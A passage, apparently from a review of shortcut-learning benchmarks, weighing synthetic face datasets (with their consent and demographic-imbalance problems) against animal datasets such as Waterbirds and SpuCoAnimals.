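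Synthetic faces are cheaper, and they suit a test for shortcuts because researchers can change the hair without changing the face, or the reverse. However, the generators usually learn from photographs of real people who were not asked for permission. They can also reproduce the imbalances of their training data. When Thong and colleagues generated 10,000 faces with each of two models trained on FFHQ, about 33% and 35% had dark skin, compared with 34% in FFHQ. *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* tried to correct CelebA-HQ's imbalance by altering its 30,000 faces to look African. This produced a more varied training set, but it gave real people a different apparent race without their permission.

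Animal datasets avoid the question of consent, although photographers may still hold rights in the pictures. Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals are free to download and have clearer labels than "blond". Researchers studying shortcut learning in general can use them for most of what they would use CelebA for, and SpuCoAnimals leaves more room for improvement. But they cannot use these datasets to test whether a method works equally well for men and women.
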